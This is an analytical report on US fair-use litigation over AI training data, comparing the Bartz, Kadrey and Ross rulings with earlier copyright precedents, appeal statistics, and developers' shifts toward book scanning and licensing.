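On 4 November Judge Lee dismissed claims against both Anthropic and Amodei but let the publishers revise their complaint, Law360 reported. The torrenting claim against Anthropic presumably survives, because Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss it. The motions did not raise fair use, so the ruling does not show whether she prefers Alsup's view of piracy or Chhabria's.

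### How later rulings have treated the first ones

Several later rulings discuss the first fair-use decisions or revisit what they decided:

| Later ruling | Earlier ruling | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alsup in Bartz, June 2025 | Bibas in Ross | Distinguished, because Ross's tool wrote nothing new and competed with the service it copied |
| Chhabria in Kadrey, June 2025 | Alsup in Bartz | Same conclusion on transformative use and lost training fees; rejected on competing books and piracy |
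| Martínez-Olguín, approving the Bartz settlement, July 2026 | Alsup in Bartz | Adopted his comment that $750 is the most common award |
| Chhabria, refusing an early appeal, July 2026 | Alsup in Bartz | Called his reasoning on piracy "a good point" but did not adopt it |
| Third Circuit in Ross, September 2026 | Bibas in Ross | Upheld the result, narrowed his reasoning on originality and rejected his view of the third factor |

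These rulings are weak evidence that other courts follow the first judges. Chhabria wrote two of them, Judge Martínez-Olguín had inherited Alsup's case, and the Third Circuit was reviewing Bibas's decision. In these rulings, no new judge adopted an earlier judge's reasoning to decide fair use in a new case. Judge Lee or Judge Stein may be the first to adopt or reject such reasoning in a new case.

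In February 2026, Morrison Foerster saw a judicial consensus forming that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. That consensus rested on only two judges of one court, who issued the only American fair-use rulings on such models in the same week. Industry groups evidently did not consider the question settled. In its November article *AI and Copyrights* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the lyrics case, called the OpenAI litigation the latest and most important opportunity to resolve it.

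### Influence on what judges and lawyers ask

The first rulings have influenced the questions raised in later cases more clearly than the answers, especially questions about how developers acquired the works. The music publishers had been suing Anthropic for almost two years when they learned about the pirated books from Alsup's opinion, and within weeks they wanted to sue over those as well. That fact would have been just as useful to them if he had excused the piracy. His legal reasoning then made it more valuable, because it led to a $1.5 billion settlement in the case before him.

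Chhabria's influence is easiest to see in the evidence plaintiffs offer of dilution. The Kadrey plaintiffs offered almost none. After he listed what they should have shown, the music publishers gathered figures on requests for lyrics and explained how AI songs reduce royalties, and the news publishers suing OpenAI calculated the cost of machine-written articles. Judge Lee's question about demand for the publishers' songs is close to the one Chhabria said plaintiffs must answer. But Chhabria wasn't the only source of that question, since the Copyright Office had endorsed the dilution theory a few weeks before he ruled.

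The 2025 California rulings had the least influence on the dispute over licences. In March 2025, three months before those rulings, Judge Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case went on. She said the publishers were asking her to define a licensing market for AI training while fair use "remains unsettled", Reuters reported (Brittain, 2025). Lawyers had argued over lost licence fees since at least the Texaco case in the 1990s, and would have done so here whatever Alsup and Chhabria had ruled.

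### Imitation or shared precedent

Judges who agree about AI training may be applying the same law rather than following one another. They all use the four fair use factors in the statute and the Supreme Court's decisions in Warhol and Google v. Oracle. Judges in California must also follow Sega v. Accolade. Under those precedents, a judge who compares the purpose of a novel with that of a general-purpose chatbot is likely to conclude independently that they differ.

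The timing of Bartz and Kadrey supports this explanation. Chhabria heard argument on 1 May 2025, more than seven weeks before Alsup ruled, and published his opinion two days after Alsup's. He had read Alsup's opinion, because he criticised it, but he is very unlikely to have taken his view of transformative use from it. The two judges also disagreed on dilution and piracy, where appellate precedent gave them the least guidance. If trial judges tended to imitate each other, Chhabria would have had the most reason to follow Alsup on those questions.

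Trial judges may also agree because an appeals court's ruling binds them. Three judges in Manhattan had disagreed about claims that OpenAI removed copyright notices from articles. On 16 September 2026, in Doe v. GitHub, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of similar claims over an AI coding model. Anthropic brought the decision to Judge Lee's attention the next day, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). If California judges now dismiss such claims, they will be obeying the Ninth Circuit, so the number of dismissals would not show how much the judges influence each other.

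Strong evidence that other judges are following Alsup and Chhabria would have to come from points that no appeals court has decided. Alsup treated keeping a permanent library of books as a separate use from training. Chhabria compared the harm from a model trained on protected books with the harm from one trained without them. A judge who adopted either idea without citing an appellate decision that required it would probably have borrowed it. A ruling that relied on the same precedents to call training transformative would be much weaker evidence.

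A judge's earlier statements can also help show whether other rulings influenced her. If Judge Lee refuses to count lost training fees, she will agree with both colleagues, but she expressed doubts about that market before they ruled. If she accepted the dilution theory after reading Kadrey and had shown no earlier interest in it, influence would be more likely, though she might have got the theory from the Copyright Office or the publishers' brief.

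Comparing circuits is the cleanest test of whether the first rulings influence other courts. Judge Stein has to follow Texaco on lost licence fees. If he still refuses to count fees for training, and cites Alsup and Chhabria for it, that would be good evidence that their reasoning influences judges outside their own court. If he counts them, the difference will probably be due to Second Circuit precedent.

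Cases about music and images will also help show whether other courts follow the first rulings. In July 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed the coming fair-use decisions, including those in the record companies' suit against Suno, before Chief Judge Dennis Saylor in Massachusetts, and the visual artists' suit against the image generator Stability AI, before Judge William Orrick in California. Massachusetts is in the First Circuit, so neither Sega nor Texaco binds Judge Saylor. Judge Orrick must follow the same circuit precedents as Alsup and Chhabria, and will have to decide whether reasoning about books also applies to pictures, a market that Chhabria expected AI to damage more.

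## How long earlier copyright rulings by trial judges have lasted

The first fair-use rulings on AI training are less than two years old, so older disputes are a better guide to how long a trial judge's ruling on a new copying technology usually lasts. Trial judges ruled early on music sampling, online music storage and search engines' copies of web pages, and no higher court overturned those three rulings. Two other rulings, on home video recorders and Google's scanned books, were appealed.

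### Music sampling

In 1991 the rapper Biz Markie released "Alone Again", which used three words and part of the music from a ballad by Gilbert O'Sullivan. Biz Markie's lawyers had asked O'Sullivan's brother and agent for permission, but the record company released the album without it. The company that owned O'Sullivan's song sued. On 17 December 1991 Judge Kevin Duffy of the Southern District of New York granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. His opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Music Sampling Grand Upright Music v. Warner Brothers Music (1991)*, opens with "Thou shalt not steal". He also asked federal prosecutors to consider charging the defendants.

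Grand Upright v. Warner contained little legal analysis. The defendants admitted the copying, so Duffy wrote that the only issue seemed to be who owned the song. He did not go through the four fair use factors or ask whether the passage was too short to count. He thought the letter asking for permission was the most persuasive evidence against the defendants, reasoning that nobody would offer to pay for a song that had no valid copyright.

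Many musicians and scholars nevertheless blame the ruling for ending hip-hop's era of dense sampling. *Hip-hop sampling aesthetics and the legacy of Grand Upright v. Warner* (McLeish, 2023) tested that belief on about 50 charting songs a year from 1988 to 1993. The average number of samples per song peaked in 1989 or 1990 and had fallen to 2.5 by 1993. Public Enemy used 23 identifiable samples in one song in 1988, but no song released after the ruling had more than 15.

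A larger share of songs had at least one sample in 1993 than in 1988, but producers turned from many short fragments to one or two long, recognisable ones. They also re-recorded passages of old songs, which requires permission from the owner of the composition but not from the owner of the recording. By 1993, 60% of the songs contained a re-recorded passage.

The timing suggests that Duffy's ruling was only part of the cause. The average was already falling in 1991, and he ruled two weeks before the end of that year. Chuck D of Public Enemy, whom McLeish quotes, said the cost of defending claims had forced the group to change its style by 1991. Warner Bros. Records already had a department for clearing samples, according to Duffy's opinion. Gangsta rap, which had a smoother sound and fewer interruptions, was also taking over the charts. The ruling most clearly affected Biz Markie, the artist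 who lost. He called his next album *All Samples Cleared!* and used four samples on it, compared with 12 on the previous one.

Appeals courts ruled on sampling much later and disagreed. In 2005 the Sixth Circuit, in a case about a brief guitar passage from a Funkadelic recording, held that anyone who samples a recording needs a licence, however short the sample. The Ninth Circuit rejected that rule in 2016. By then record companies had routinely been getting permission for samples for about 25 years.

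### Online music storage

In January 2000, MP3.com launched a service that let people listen to their CDs from any computer with an internet connection. The company bought tens of thousands of CDs and copied them onto its own servers, so customers did not need to upload their music. To play MP3.com's copy of a CD, a customer had to either put their own disc into a computer for a few seconds to prove ownership or buy the CD from a partner shop.

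The record companies sued, and in April Judge Jed Rakoff, the Manhattan judge who later let The Intercept's claim against OpenAI go ahead, ruled against MP3.com. In *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. MP3.com, Inc.*, Rakoff (2000) wrote that sending the same recordings through another medium may be innovative but is not transformative. MP3.com argued that it could only increase CD sales, since its customers had to own the CDs. Rakoff answered that helping sales in one market gives nobody the right to take over another. He added that the labels had already begun to license online services, and would have been free to refuse such licenses.

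MP3.com bought every disc it copied, as Anthropic later bought the books it scanned. Judge Alsup accepted Anthropic's scanning partly because nobody outside the company received the files, while MP3.com played its copies to customers.

In September 2000 Rakoff found the infringement wilful and set statutory damages at $25,000 per CD, or roughly $118 million even by MP3.com's count of about 4,700 Universal CDs. Facing that sum, the company settled with Universal for $53.4 million in November, and Universal's parent bought MP3.com the following year. As in Bartz, the settlement came before an appeals court could review the judge's ruling.

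Later music services stayed within the limits Rakoff had set. When Amazon and Google launched online music lockers without licences in 2011, customers had to upload their own files. Apple wanted to match customers' songs to its own master copies, much as MP3.com had done, and it bought licences from the major labels first. But a careful lawyer in 2011 could have recommended the same approach without citing Rakoff, because other rulings supported it. The Ninth Circuit had ruled against the file-sharing service Napster in 2001, and in 2008 the Second Circuit held that when a customer orders a recording on a cable company's remote video recorder, the customer makes the copy.

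### Cached web pages

Google used to store a copy of each web page it indexed and offer it through a "Cached" link in the search results. Site owners could prevent this by adding a line of code, the no-archive tag. Blake Field, a lawyer and writer in Nevada, knew about the tag. In January 2004 he wrote 51 works in three days, registered the copyrights, and posted the works without the tag on a site open to search engines. He then sued Google for $2.55 million.

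In January 2006, in *Blake A. Field VS Google, Inc* (Jones 2006), Judge Robert Jones of the federal court in Nevada ruled for Google on every ground it had raised. He held that a user who clicks a link to Google's cached copy of a page makes the copy. Even if Google were the copier, he held, Field's silence amounted to a licence, and Field could not sue over conduct that his silence had encouraged. The links were also fair use because they served purposes the original page could not, such as showing a page that was offline or revealing how it had changed. The docket shows that Google had submitted the text as a proposed order, so the ruling matches almost everything Google argued, and it is hard to tell which reason mattered most to the judge.

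People outside the case welcomed the Field ruling at once. In EFF's *Important Milestone for Digital Copyright Law*, the lawyer Fred von Lohmann wrote that it cleared away questions that had "troubled the entire search engine industry". He also expected it to help Google in the lawsuit over its scanned books. Band (2007) advised research libraries that Field and a similar Pennsylvania ruling, Parker v. Google, gave them viable legal grounds for archiving websites, which they had not done systematically because of the threat of liability. Neither ruling bound any other court, so this is good evidence that unreviewed trial rulings can change legal advice, though it does not show how many libraries acted on that advice.

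Search engines changed little. Google had offered cached links since 1998 without being sued, Yahoo and MSN offered them too, and the no-archive tag had been an industry standard for years. Jones approved an existing custom, so few companies had a reason to challenge his ruling.

Jones also relied heavily on Kelly v. Arriba Soft (2003), in which the Ninth Circuit had allowed a search engine to copy whole photographs to show as thumbnails. A month after his ruling, a judge in Los Angeles found that Google's thumbnails were probably not fair use, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that judge in 2007. The two appeals decisions did more than Field to settle the law for search engines.

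Jones's reasoning that silence can count as permission has had less success. In 2013 Judge Denise Cote of Manhattan ruled against Meltwater, a news-monitoring service that had copied Associated Press articles, and refused to treat a publisher's failure to block crawlers as permission. OpenAI is now making an argument similar to Jones's before Judge Stein about its browsing tool. The Field ruling would give OpenAI limited help, because Field admitted that he knew how to refuse and had deliberately let Google copy his work.

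### Two rulings that went to appeal

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder. Judge Warren Ferguson of Los Angeles ruled in 1979 that recording television programmes at home was fair use. The Ninth Circuit reversed him in 1981, and in January 1984 the Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit by five votes to four. Viewers copied entire programmes, which was a difficulty for Sony. Reese (2015), a law professor, explains that this did not defeat the defence because someone who wants to watch a programme once at a later time has to record all of it.

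Ferguson's ruling prevailed in the end, but for more than two years the highest court to have ruled on the case had rejected it. In the meantime, Americans kept buying video recorders by the million, and the studios began selling films on cassette. A manufacturer that had left the market because of the 1981 decision would have been acting on a ruling that was later reversed.

Authors Guild v. Google moved more directly but more slowly. Authors sued in 2005 over Google's scanning of library books, and Google kept scanning during the case. Judge Denny Chin rejected a proposed settlement in 2011 and found fair use in November 2013. By then he was an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, as Judge Bibas was in Ross.

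The Second Circuit upheld Chin's ruling in October 2015. Judge Pierre Leval, whose 1990 article had introduced the idea of transformative use, wrote the opinion. A commentator on the Duke University Libraries blog thought the authors had little hope of Supreme Court review. Critics had accused other courts of stretching Leval's approach too far, but in this case Leval had applied it himself. In April 2016, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

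Google had already copied more than 20 million books when Chin ruled. His ruling had its larger effect through the appeal, which made his view binding precedent in New York, including for the OpenAI cases.

In both cases the trial ruling stood alone for about two years before an appeals court reviewed it. In Ross, that took a little over nineteen months. A developer may therefore have to train several generations of models before it learns whether it can rely on a first ruling.

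### How often appeals courts reverse

Lawyers have long believed that appeals courts are unusually likely to overturn fair-use rulings, and the Supreme Court's best-known cases encourage the belief. In Sony, in a 1985 case about President Ford's memoirs and in Campbell v. Acuff-Rose (1994), about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Court reversed an appeals court that had itself reversed the trial judge. In Google v. Oracle (2021), it restored a jury's finding of fair use from a trial before Judge Alsup. But in the Warhol case, the Court agreed with the appeals court that the trial judge had been wrong to accept the fair-use defence.

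Beebe (2008), in *An empirical study of U.S. copyright fair use opinions, 1978-2005*, found that the belief does not hold for ordinary cases. He collected the federal opinions that made substantial use of the four-factor test and counted how often appeals courts had overturned the trial judge. His 2020 update extended the count to 2019. Reese made a separate count of appeals decisions after Campbell:

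| Count | Years | Appeals decisions | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beebe, original study | 1978–2005 | 71 | 24 (33.8%) |
| Beebe, added by the update | 2006–2019 | 44 | 12 (27.3%) |
| Beebe, all years | 1978–2019 | 115 | 36 (31.3%) |
| Reese | 1994–2014 | 57 | 14 (24.6%) |

Reese also found two mixed results, in which the appeals court upheld the ruling on one use and overturned it on another. The two researchers' counts overlap, so they do not independently confirm each other. Beebe points out that the fall in his figures after 2005 is small enough to be chance.

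These rates are close to normal. Beebe cites an estimate that federal appeals courts reversed in 32% of all their decisions between 1980 and 2002. The flexibility of the fair use test may protect trial judges from reversal as well as expose them to it, since an appeals court can often find a reasonable way to reach the same result.

Rulings that find fair use may be slightly less likely to last than rulings that reject it. Reese counted 20 of 30 rulings for fair use upheld in full, compared with 21 of 26 against it. Alsup and Chhabria both found fair use for training, so their rulings fall in the group upheld less often, but the gap amounts to only a few cases.

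### The rulings nobody appeals

Most trial rulings on fair use never reach an appeals court. The original study covered 211 trial-court opinions, and the losing side appealed 53 of them (25.1%). Appeals courts upheld 35 and reversed 18. The other 158 stood without review. The appeal rate was fairly high compared with federal trial courts generally, where parties appealed 10.9% of cases between 1987 and 1996, and 21% of those that ended in a judgment for one side.

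The opinions are themselves a small remnant of the disputes. Copyright owners filed about 2,000 suits a year during the period Beebe studied, or some 56,000 over 28 years:

56,000 suits ÷ 211 opinions = about 265 suits for each trial-court opinion on fair use

Many of those suits did not involve fair use. Others ended in a settlement, or in default because the defendant never answered. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of copyright suits that settle, partly because parties often settle privately and then drop the case. Beebe suggests that the unpredictability of fair use may lead defendants to settle, especially when a small change to their work would remove the risk of a large award.

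The reversal rates cover only rulings that were appealed, and a party usually appeals only if it has enough money, enough at stake and a decent argument that the judge was wrong. Unchallenged rulings probably contain fewer mistakes than appealed ones, so a 31% reversal rate doesn't mean that 31% of all trial rulings are wrong.

Settlements can bias the figures the other way, because a losing defendant with a strong case for appeal may pay to settle instead. MP3.com's arguments might have failed on appeal, but Rakoff's damages ruling made it very costly to find out. A weak ruling in such a dispute can stand for decades without being tested on appeal.

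The older cases described here are also a selected group, because they are the ones lawyers remember. In his update, Beebe warns that leading cases do not necessarily reflect or influence everyday fair use decisions, particularly in the trial courts. Nobody has compiled a list of the ignored and forgotten first rulings on new copying technologies.

At least some courts cite trial rulings that no appeals court has reviewed. Beebe counted how often judges elsewhere cited fair-use opinions from the Southern District of New York, the trial court of Duffy, Rakoff and now Stein. On average, each opinion from outside the Second Circuit cited 0.56 of them. Only the appeals courts of the Second and Ninth Circuits scored higher on this measure. But judges also cite rulings to disagree with them or to fill out a list, so the figure is an upper limit on how often they followed one.

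### A rough estimate for an early ruling

These figures give a starting estimate for an ordinary trial ruling on fair use, using the 25% appeal rate and the 31% reversal rate:

- never reviewed: 75%
- reviewed and upheld: 25% × 69% = about 17%
- overturned: 25% × 31% = about 8%

On these numbers, about 92% of trial rulings stay in place, most of them because nobody asked a higher court to look.

Early AI rulings are more likely to reach an appeals court. The questions are new, the parties can afford lawyers, and copyright owners across several industries want an answer. Of the three rulings from 2025, the Third Circuit has already reviewed the one in Ross. The settlement in Bartz has closed off review of Alsup's, and Chhabria has said he wants to send the issue in Kadrey to the Ninth Circuit once a Meta case reaches final judgment. If two of the three end up on appeal, and appeals courts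 reverse at the usual rate, the chance that any one of them is overturned is:

67% × 31% = about 21%

One in five is a rough guess. The reversal rate behind it comes from only 115 appeals decisions, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 23% to 40%. The chance that a ruling is appealed and reversed is about 6% with the ordinary appeal rate and the lower reversal rate, and about 27% with the higher appeal rate and the higher reversal rate.

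These numbers are also an uncertain guide to the AI rulings because most of the disputes behind them had nothing to do with new technology. Of the 25 trial-court opinions on fair use in 2018, 18 concerned copied photographs, often on websites. A judge in such a case can usually find an appeals decision on similar facts. Alsup and Chhabria had none on training a chatbot, and they disagreed over competing books, so the Ninth Circuit cannot fully agree with both. This is a reason to expect more reversals than usual. However, both judges found that training was transformative, and an appeals court could uphold either result on that ground without settling the other questions.

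The estimate also covers only results, and a trial judge's reasoning is less likely to last. Developers outside a case can rely only on that reasoning. Ross would count as an affirmance in all these studies, although the Third Circuit replaced part of Bibas's reasoning. None of the studies counted how often an appeals court upheld a result for different reasons.

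## What AI developers changed in how they get training data

A trial judge's ruling binds only the parties to the case, so it affects other authors only if developers change what they do. The clearest change since June 2025 is in how developers get books. Court papers and press reports show that Anthropic, Meta, Apple and Amazon have run projects to scan printed copies. Changes in licensing, web crawling and record-keeping are smaller or harder to date. Developers publish little about what they train on, so most of the evidence comes from lawsuits and leaks, and it covers only companies that have been sued or investigated.

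### Shadow libraries

Anthropic and Meta downloaded pirated books between 2021 and 2024, and other developers may have done the same. In *Cambronne v. Anthropic Amended Complaint* (2026), John Carreyrou and other authors allege that xAI and Perplexity also relied on pirated books, that Apple trained on The Pile and Books3, and that Nvidia contacted Anna's Archive directly. Apple has admitted part of this, saying it used a subset of the open dataset RedPajama that contained books, but for research, according to *Hendrix v. Apple*, a ChatGPT Is Eating the World page on a suit by the novelist Grady Hendrix and other authors. In its answer to that suit, Apple (2026) called its use fair and cited a decision that let a company copy thousands of student papers to detect plagiarism.

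Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the downloading has stopped. Anthropic downloaded its copy of LibGen in June 2021, and the music publishers suing it learned of this only four years later, so a download made this year might stay hidden until about 2030.

A contract that predates the rulings gives slightly better evidence. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal under which an unnamed technology company would train on their books. The Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* lists the terms, which include the company's pledge not to scrape text from piracy sites. So at least one developer was willing to promise this seven months before Judge Alsup ruled.

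Companies that already hold pirated files have to decide whether to delete them. Alsup treated keeping a permanent library as an infringement separate from training, which gives companies a reason to do so. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy two of its collections. In *Hendrix v Apple* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that Apple still keeps thousands of pirated books for future models. They allege this "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they cannot yet prove.

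Deleting the files also carries a legal risk. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve evidence, and the news publishers suing OpenAI have accused it of destroying evidence. The Bartz settlement lets Anthropic keep whatever it has a legal duty to preserve. A company that nobody has sued or threatened is freer to delete its files, but in Alsup's view it would still owe damages for the download.

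### Buying and scanning printed books

Anthropic began its scanning programme, Project Panama, in early 2024, more than a year before Alsup approved it. Court documents unsealed since then show that Anthropic asked a scanning company to convert between 500,000 and two million books in six months, according to Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn’t want us to know*. The Law Society of Ireland's *Destructive scanning and the ‘fair use’ doctrine* reports that a hydraulic cutter cut off the spines, and scanners then processed 80 to 120 pages a minute.

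Meta's Project Vellum and Apple's Project Borders both date from 2025, according to the book-trade newsletter The Publisher (*Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say*, 2026). The public details of Apple's project come from the Hendrix authors' amended complaint and remain allegations. They allege that Apple expanded the project after working out that buying and digitising books was cheaper than licensing e-books from publishers (The Bookseller, *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training*). They also quote an Apple engineer who described the goal as a repository of all the printed information in the world. Apple has asked the court to keep the number of scanned books secret (Entangled Text, *Apple scanned print books for its AI*, 2026).

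A tracking device revealed Amazon's programme of buying and scanning books. In July 2026 a bookseller received an order for around 1,000 books through Biblio, an online marketplace, and agreed to hide an Apple AirTag in one of them, according to a summary by the programmer Willison (2026). 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* traces the AirTag to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where staff cut off the bindings, scan the pages and discard them. Amazon told a local television station that it "purchases books through commercial channels", according to KTNV's *Book destruction draws ire*.

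An anonymous worker interviewed in 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* counted 20 to 25 scanners. The books were new and used, in several languages, and some seemed to come from libraries. If 20 scanners ran at the speed of Anthropic's contractor for an eight-hour shift, they would read:

20 scanners × 100 pages a minute × 480 minutes = 960,000 pages, or about 3,200 books

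Over 300 working days, that comes to nearly a million books. The real number is probably lower, because staff have to load the machines and sort out duplicates.

Other bulk orders are harder to trace because marketplaces such as Biblio hide buyers' names. One dealer used to sell about 20 books in a good week and has sold several hundred a week since April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are reportedly shredding millions of books to train models*. The orders covered only books with an ISBN, and there is no proof that an AI company placed them. A Dutch bookseller at first thought a request for 3,000 copies was spam, according to Sataua's *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* (2026). Anthropic has told the BBC that none of its programmes buys and destroys rare or antiquarian books, Fast Company Middle East reported.

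Copyright owners have criticized the destruction, including Kupferschmid (2026) in *AI Developers' Trail of Book Destruction*, an article for the Copyright Alliance. But Alsup's ruling gives developers a legal reason to destroy the paper copies, because he accepted Anthropic's scans as replacements for them. A company that scanned its books without damaging them and then resold them could not argue that the scans were replacements. The practice predates the ruling, but the ruling made the most wasteful method the safest one legally.

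### Licensing

Developers were paying for text well before any judge ruled on training. Publishers Weekly's *An AI Licensing Primer for Book Publishers* (2024) reported that the academic publishers Wiley and Taylor & Francis signed multimillion-dollar deals with AI companies in 2024, and that HarperCollins's unnamed customer was Microsoft. OpenAI also had agreements with several news companies that year.

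AI companies have continued to sign licensing deals since the June 2025 rulings. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Condé Nast had signed a multi-year licence. Lawsuits have continued too. The November update of *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list in the trade publication Press Gazette, added suits by US newspapers against Brave Software and by Canadian publishers against Anthropic. *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (Slashdot, 2026) reported a September count of at least 15 suits by authors and about ten by publishers, and said some publishers had formed partnerships with AI companies. These examples don't show whether licensing sped up after the rulings, which would take a dated list of all deals, including private ones.

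Alsup's ruling probably made book licences less attractive by reducing the legal risk of scanning books instead. Meta dropped its licensing talks in 2023 after finding the same books on a pirate site, and the Hendrix plaintiffs say Apple compared the price of e-book licences with the price of scanning. Both companies had a cheaper way to get the text.

### The price of one book

Anthropic has spent tens of millions of dollars acquiring millions of books, according to Midlane (2026), in *AI Firms Are Buying up Old Books, Then Scanning and Destroying Them*, who cites the Washington Post. That is too vague for an exact price, but it sets limits:

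$20 million ÷ 5 million books = $4

$90 million ÷ 2 million books = $45

A middle guess of $50 million for five million books works out to $10 per book. The total may leave out some scanning costs, but a three-minute scan should not add much. The table compares the $10 figure with the price of a licence and the Bartz payment.

| Route | Price per book | What the money buys | What it does not buy |
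|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and scanning | About $10 | A copy to train on indefinitely, if Alsup's ruling holds | Anyone's permission |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000, split between author and publisher | Permission to train for up to three years | Training after the term, or a release for earlier copying |
| Bartz settlement | $3,109 | An end to claims over past downloading and training | Any future training, or a release for what Claude writes |

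Buying and scanning the 482,460 works on the Bartz list would have cost about $4.8 million, and licensing them at the HarperCollins price would have cost about $2.4 billion. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion, roughly 300 times the cost of buying and scanning them.

The licence price is the least reliable guide to what a large collection would cost. HarperCollins offered only selected older non-fiction titles, and each author had to agree, so a developer licensing half a million books would expect a discount. The three-year term may also be worth more than it seems. *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (Publishers Weekly, 2024) quotes an agent who doubted that anyone could untrain a model when the licence expired.

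The Bartz payment settled a piracy claim, so it is not a price for training. Authors' lawyers may still cite it when they negotiate licences, while developers will cite the lower price of a used copy of a book.

### What the licences prove

Copyright owners treat the deals as evidence of a market that unlicensed training harms. The Authors Guild argues that licensing must replace unlicensed use because it lets authors refuse or set conditions. The Guild sees litigation and licensing as two ways to enforce the same rights. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Accused of AI Copyright Infringement by SUNY Professors* (2025) reports that in October 2025 two professors who sued Apple valued the market for training licences at about $2.5 billion and said it might approach $30 billion within a decade. Those figures come from plaintiffs who would benefit from a large market. In the copyright owners' view,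 the Bartz settlement helped build the market by showing how much refusing to pay can cost.

Defenders of fair use, including Sag in his brief in the OpenAI case, reply that companies sign licences to get access to material or to avoid lawsuits, and that signing for either reason does not prove they have a duty to pay for training.

The HarperCollins price fits both views. A company that could buy a book for $10 offered $5,000, so it was paying for something other than the text. Some of the money may have been for clean files, but most of it was probably for protection from a lawsuit, when no court had yet ruled on training a chatbot. Sag would call that the price of avoiding litigation. An author would answer that people pay for any right partly because its owner could otherwise sue them. The argument is circular in the same way as the dispute over lost fees in Bartz and Kadrey.

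If appeals courts uphold fair use, payments for old books available second-hand should shrink, while payments for new articles, paywalled archives and well-organised files should continue. If the book payments did not shrink, Sag's explanation would look weaker.

### Web crawling and opt-outs

The 2025 fair-use rulings have barely changed web crawling, because none decided whether developers may copy web pages. The plaintiffs in Kadrey sued over their books, although Meta had trained its first Llama models mostly on web pages.

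Site owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but they need to know what the crawlers are for. Apple ran its crawler, Applebot, for nearly nine years before disclosing that it would use the data it collected to train AI, according to the Joseph Saveri Law Firm, which represents authors suing Apple. Judge Stein's rejection of Ziff Davis's robots.txt claim gives developers little reason to honour such requests, though ignoring them may still matter when a court decides whether the use was fair or whether a publisher gave permission.

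European law creates a stronger incentive. A 2019 EU directive lets copyright owners opt out of commercial text and data mining. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs, even if they train the models elsewhere. Developers that want to sell in Europe therefore have a reason to check robots.txt, and no American fair-use ruling has given them one.

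According to Entangled Text's *News publishers expand AI coalition as legal fights* (2026), SPUR, a coalition of more than 80 publishers, has also introduced a standard for tracking how AI agents use and cite articles after crawlers collect them, and for reporting that use back. The standard depends on developers' cooperation, so for now it shows what publishers want more than what developers are doing.

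### Records and output filters

Bartz gives developers reasons both to keep better records and to fear them. Alsup counted against Anthropic a spreadsheet that the company had withdrawn, and purchase records would help a developer prove that it bought its books. But Anthropic's catalogue of its LibGen files also helped the authors get their class certified, while the company paid nothing in the settlement for Books3, the collection with the worst records.

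The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained on, but not a list of every work. California passed a similar law in 2024. The disclosures required by either law would not be enough for a novelist to find out whether a model was trained on her book.

Anthropic and Meta were already limiting what their models could repeat before the rulings. The HarperCollins deal limited output to 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book. Meta trained its Llama models on unlicensed books, but the tests in Kadrey never drew out more than 50 words, well within that limit.

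The rulings still made filters more valuable, since Alsup's finding depended partly on Claude not giving users copies of the authors' work. Anthropic now relies on its filters in the lyrics case and says it strengthened them (PayAuthors). But filters would not have helped Ross, because its search engine never showed anyone a headnote.

### Where the rulings give conflicting advice

Lawyers have drawn fairly simple advice from the two California rulings. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library*, for example, reads Bartz as finding training fair at least when the developer obtained the works lawfully. That is sound advice for a company that expects to face Alsup's reasoning, but it covers only part of the risk. Applying the three rulings to some hypothetical developers shows the gaps:

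| What the developer does | Alsup's reasoning | Chhabria's reasoning | Third Circuit's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys and scans novels to train a general chatbot | Fair | Fair, unless authors prove that competing books hurt their sales | Probably depends on how close the chatbot's purpose is to a novel's |
| Downloads pirated novels for the same chatbot, then deletes them | Probably not fair | Much the same as if it had bought them | Unclear, though bad faith may count against it |
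| Buys tax guides to train a chatbot that replaces them | Probably fair if it repeats none of their text | Probably not fair | Probably not fair |

The entries are inferences, since none of these judges has decided such a case. The novels in the first two rows show how far apart the California judges are. Under Alsup's approach, a developer should spend its money on books, while under Chhabria's it should hire economists who can show that its model has not reduced authors' sales, because buying books lawfully does not stop the model from flooding the market.

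The usual advice for the tax guides is to get a licence, but the publisher may refuse because it has little reason to license its work to a company that wants to replace it. Westlaw refused to give Ross a licence. A developer that is refused would have to train on other material, as the Third Circuit thought Ross should have done with free court opinions.

Signing licences can also weaken a developer's fair use defence in New York. Under the Second Circuit's Texaco decision, lost licence fees can count as harm if a workable licensing market exists, and a developer that signs many training licences gives other copyright owners evidence of such a market. Its lawyers may therefore prefer to describe each deal as payment for access, so published descriptions of licences are poor evidence of why companies signed them.

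*Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, an article by the law firm Stevens & Lee written between the appeal hearing and the decision in Ross, predicted that a win for Thomson Reuters would probably speed up the move towards licensing. The decision is only two months old, so deals announced since then were probably under negotiation before it.

### Whether the rulings caused the changes

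Scanning is the strongest evidence that Alsup's ruling changed what developers did, but the dates leave room for doubt. Anthropic started scanning more than a year before the ruling. Apple and Meta started in 2025, but a project that began in January could not have been a response to a ruling in June. The Hendrix plaintiffs' account of Apple's costs fits a response better, because it describes Apple expanding an existing project. A company that compares the price of scanning with the price of a licence must believe that scanning without a licence is reasonably safe, and the ruling was the best available support for that belief.

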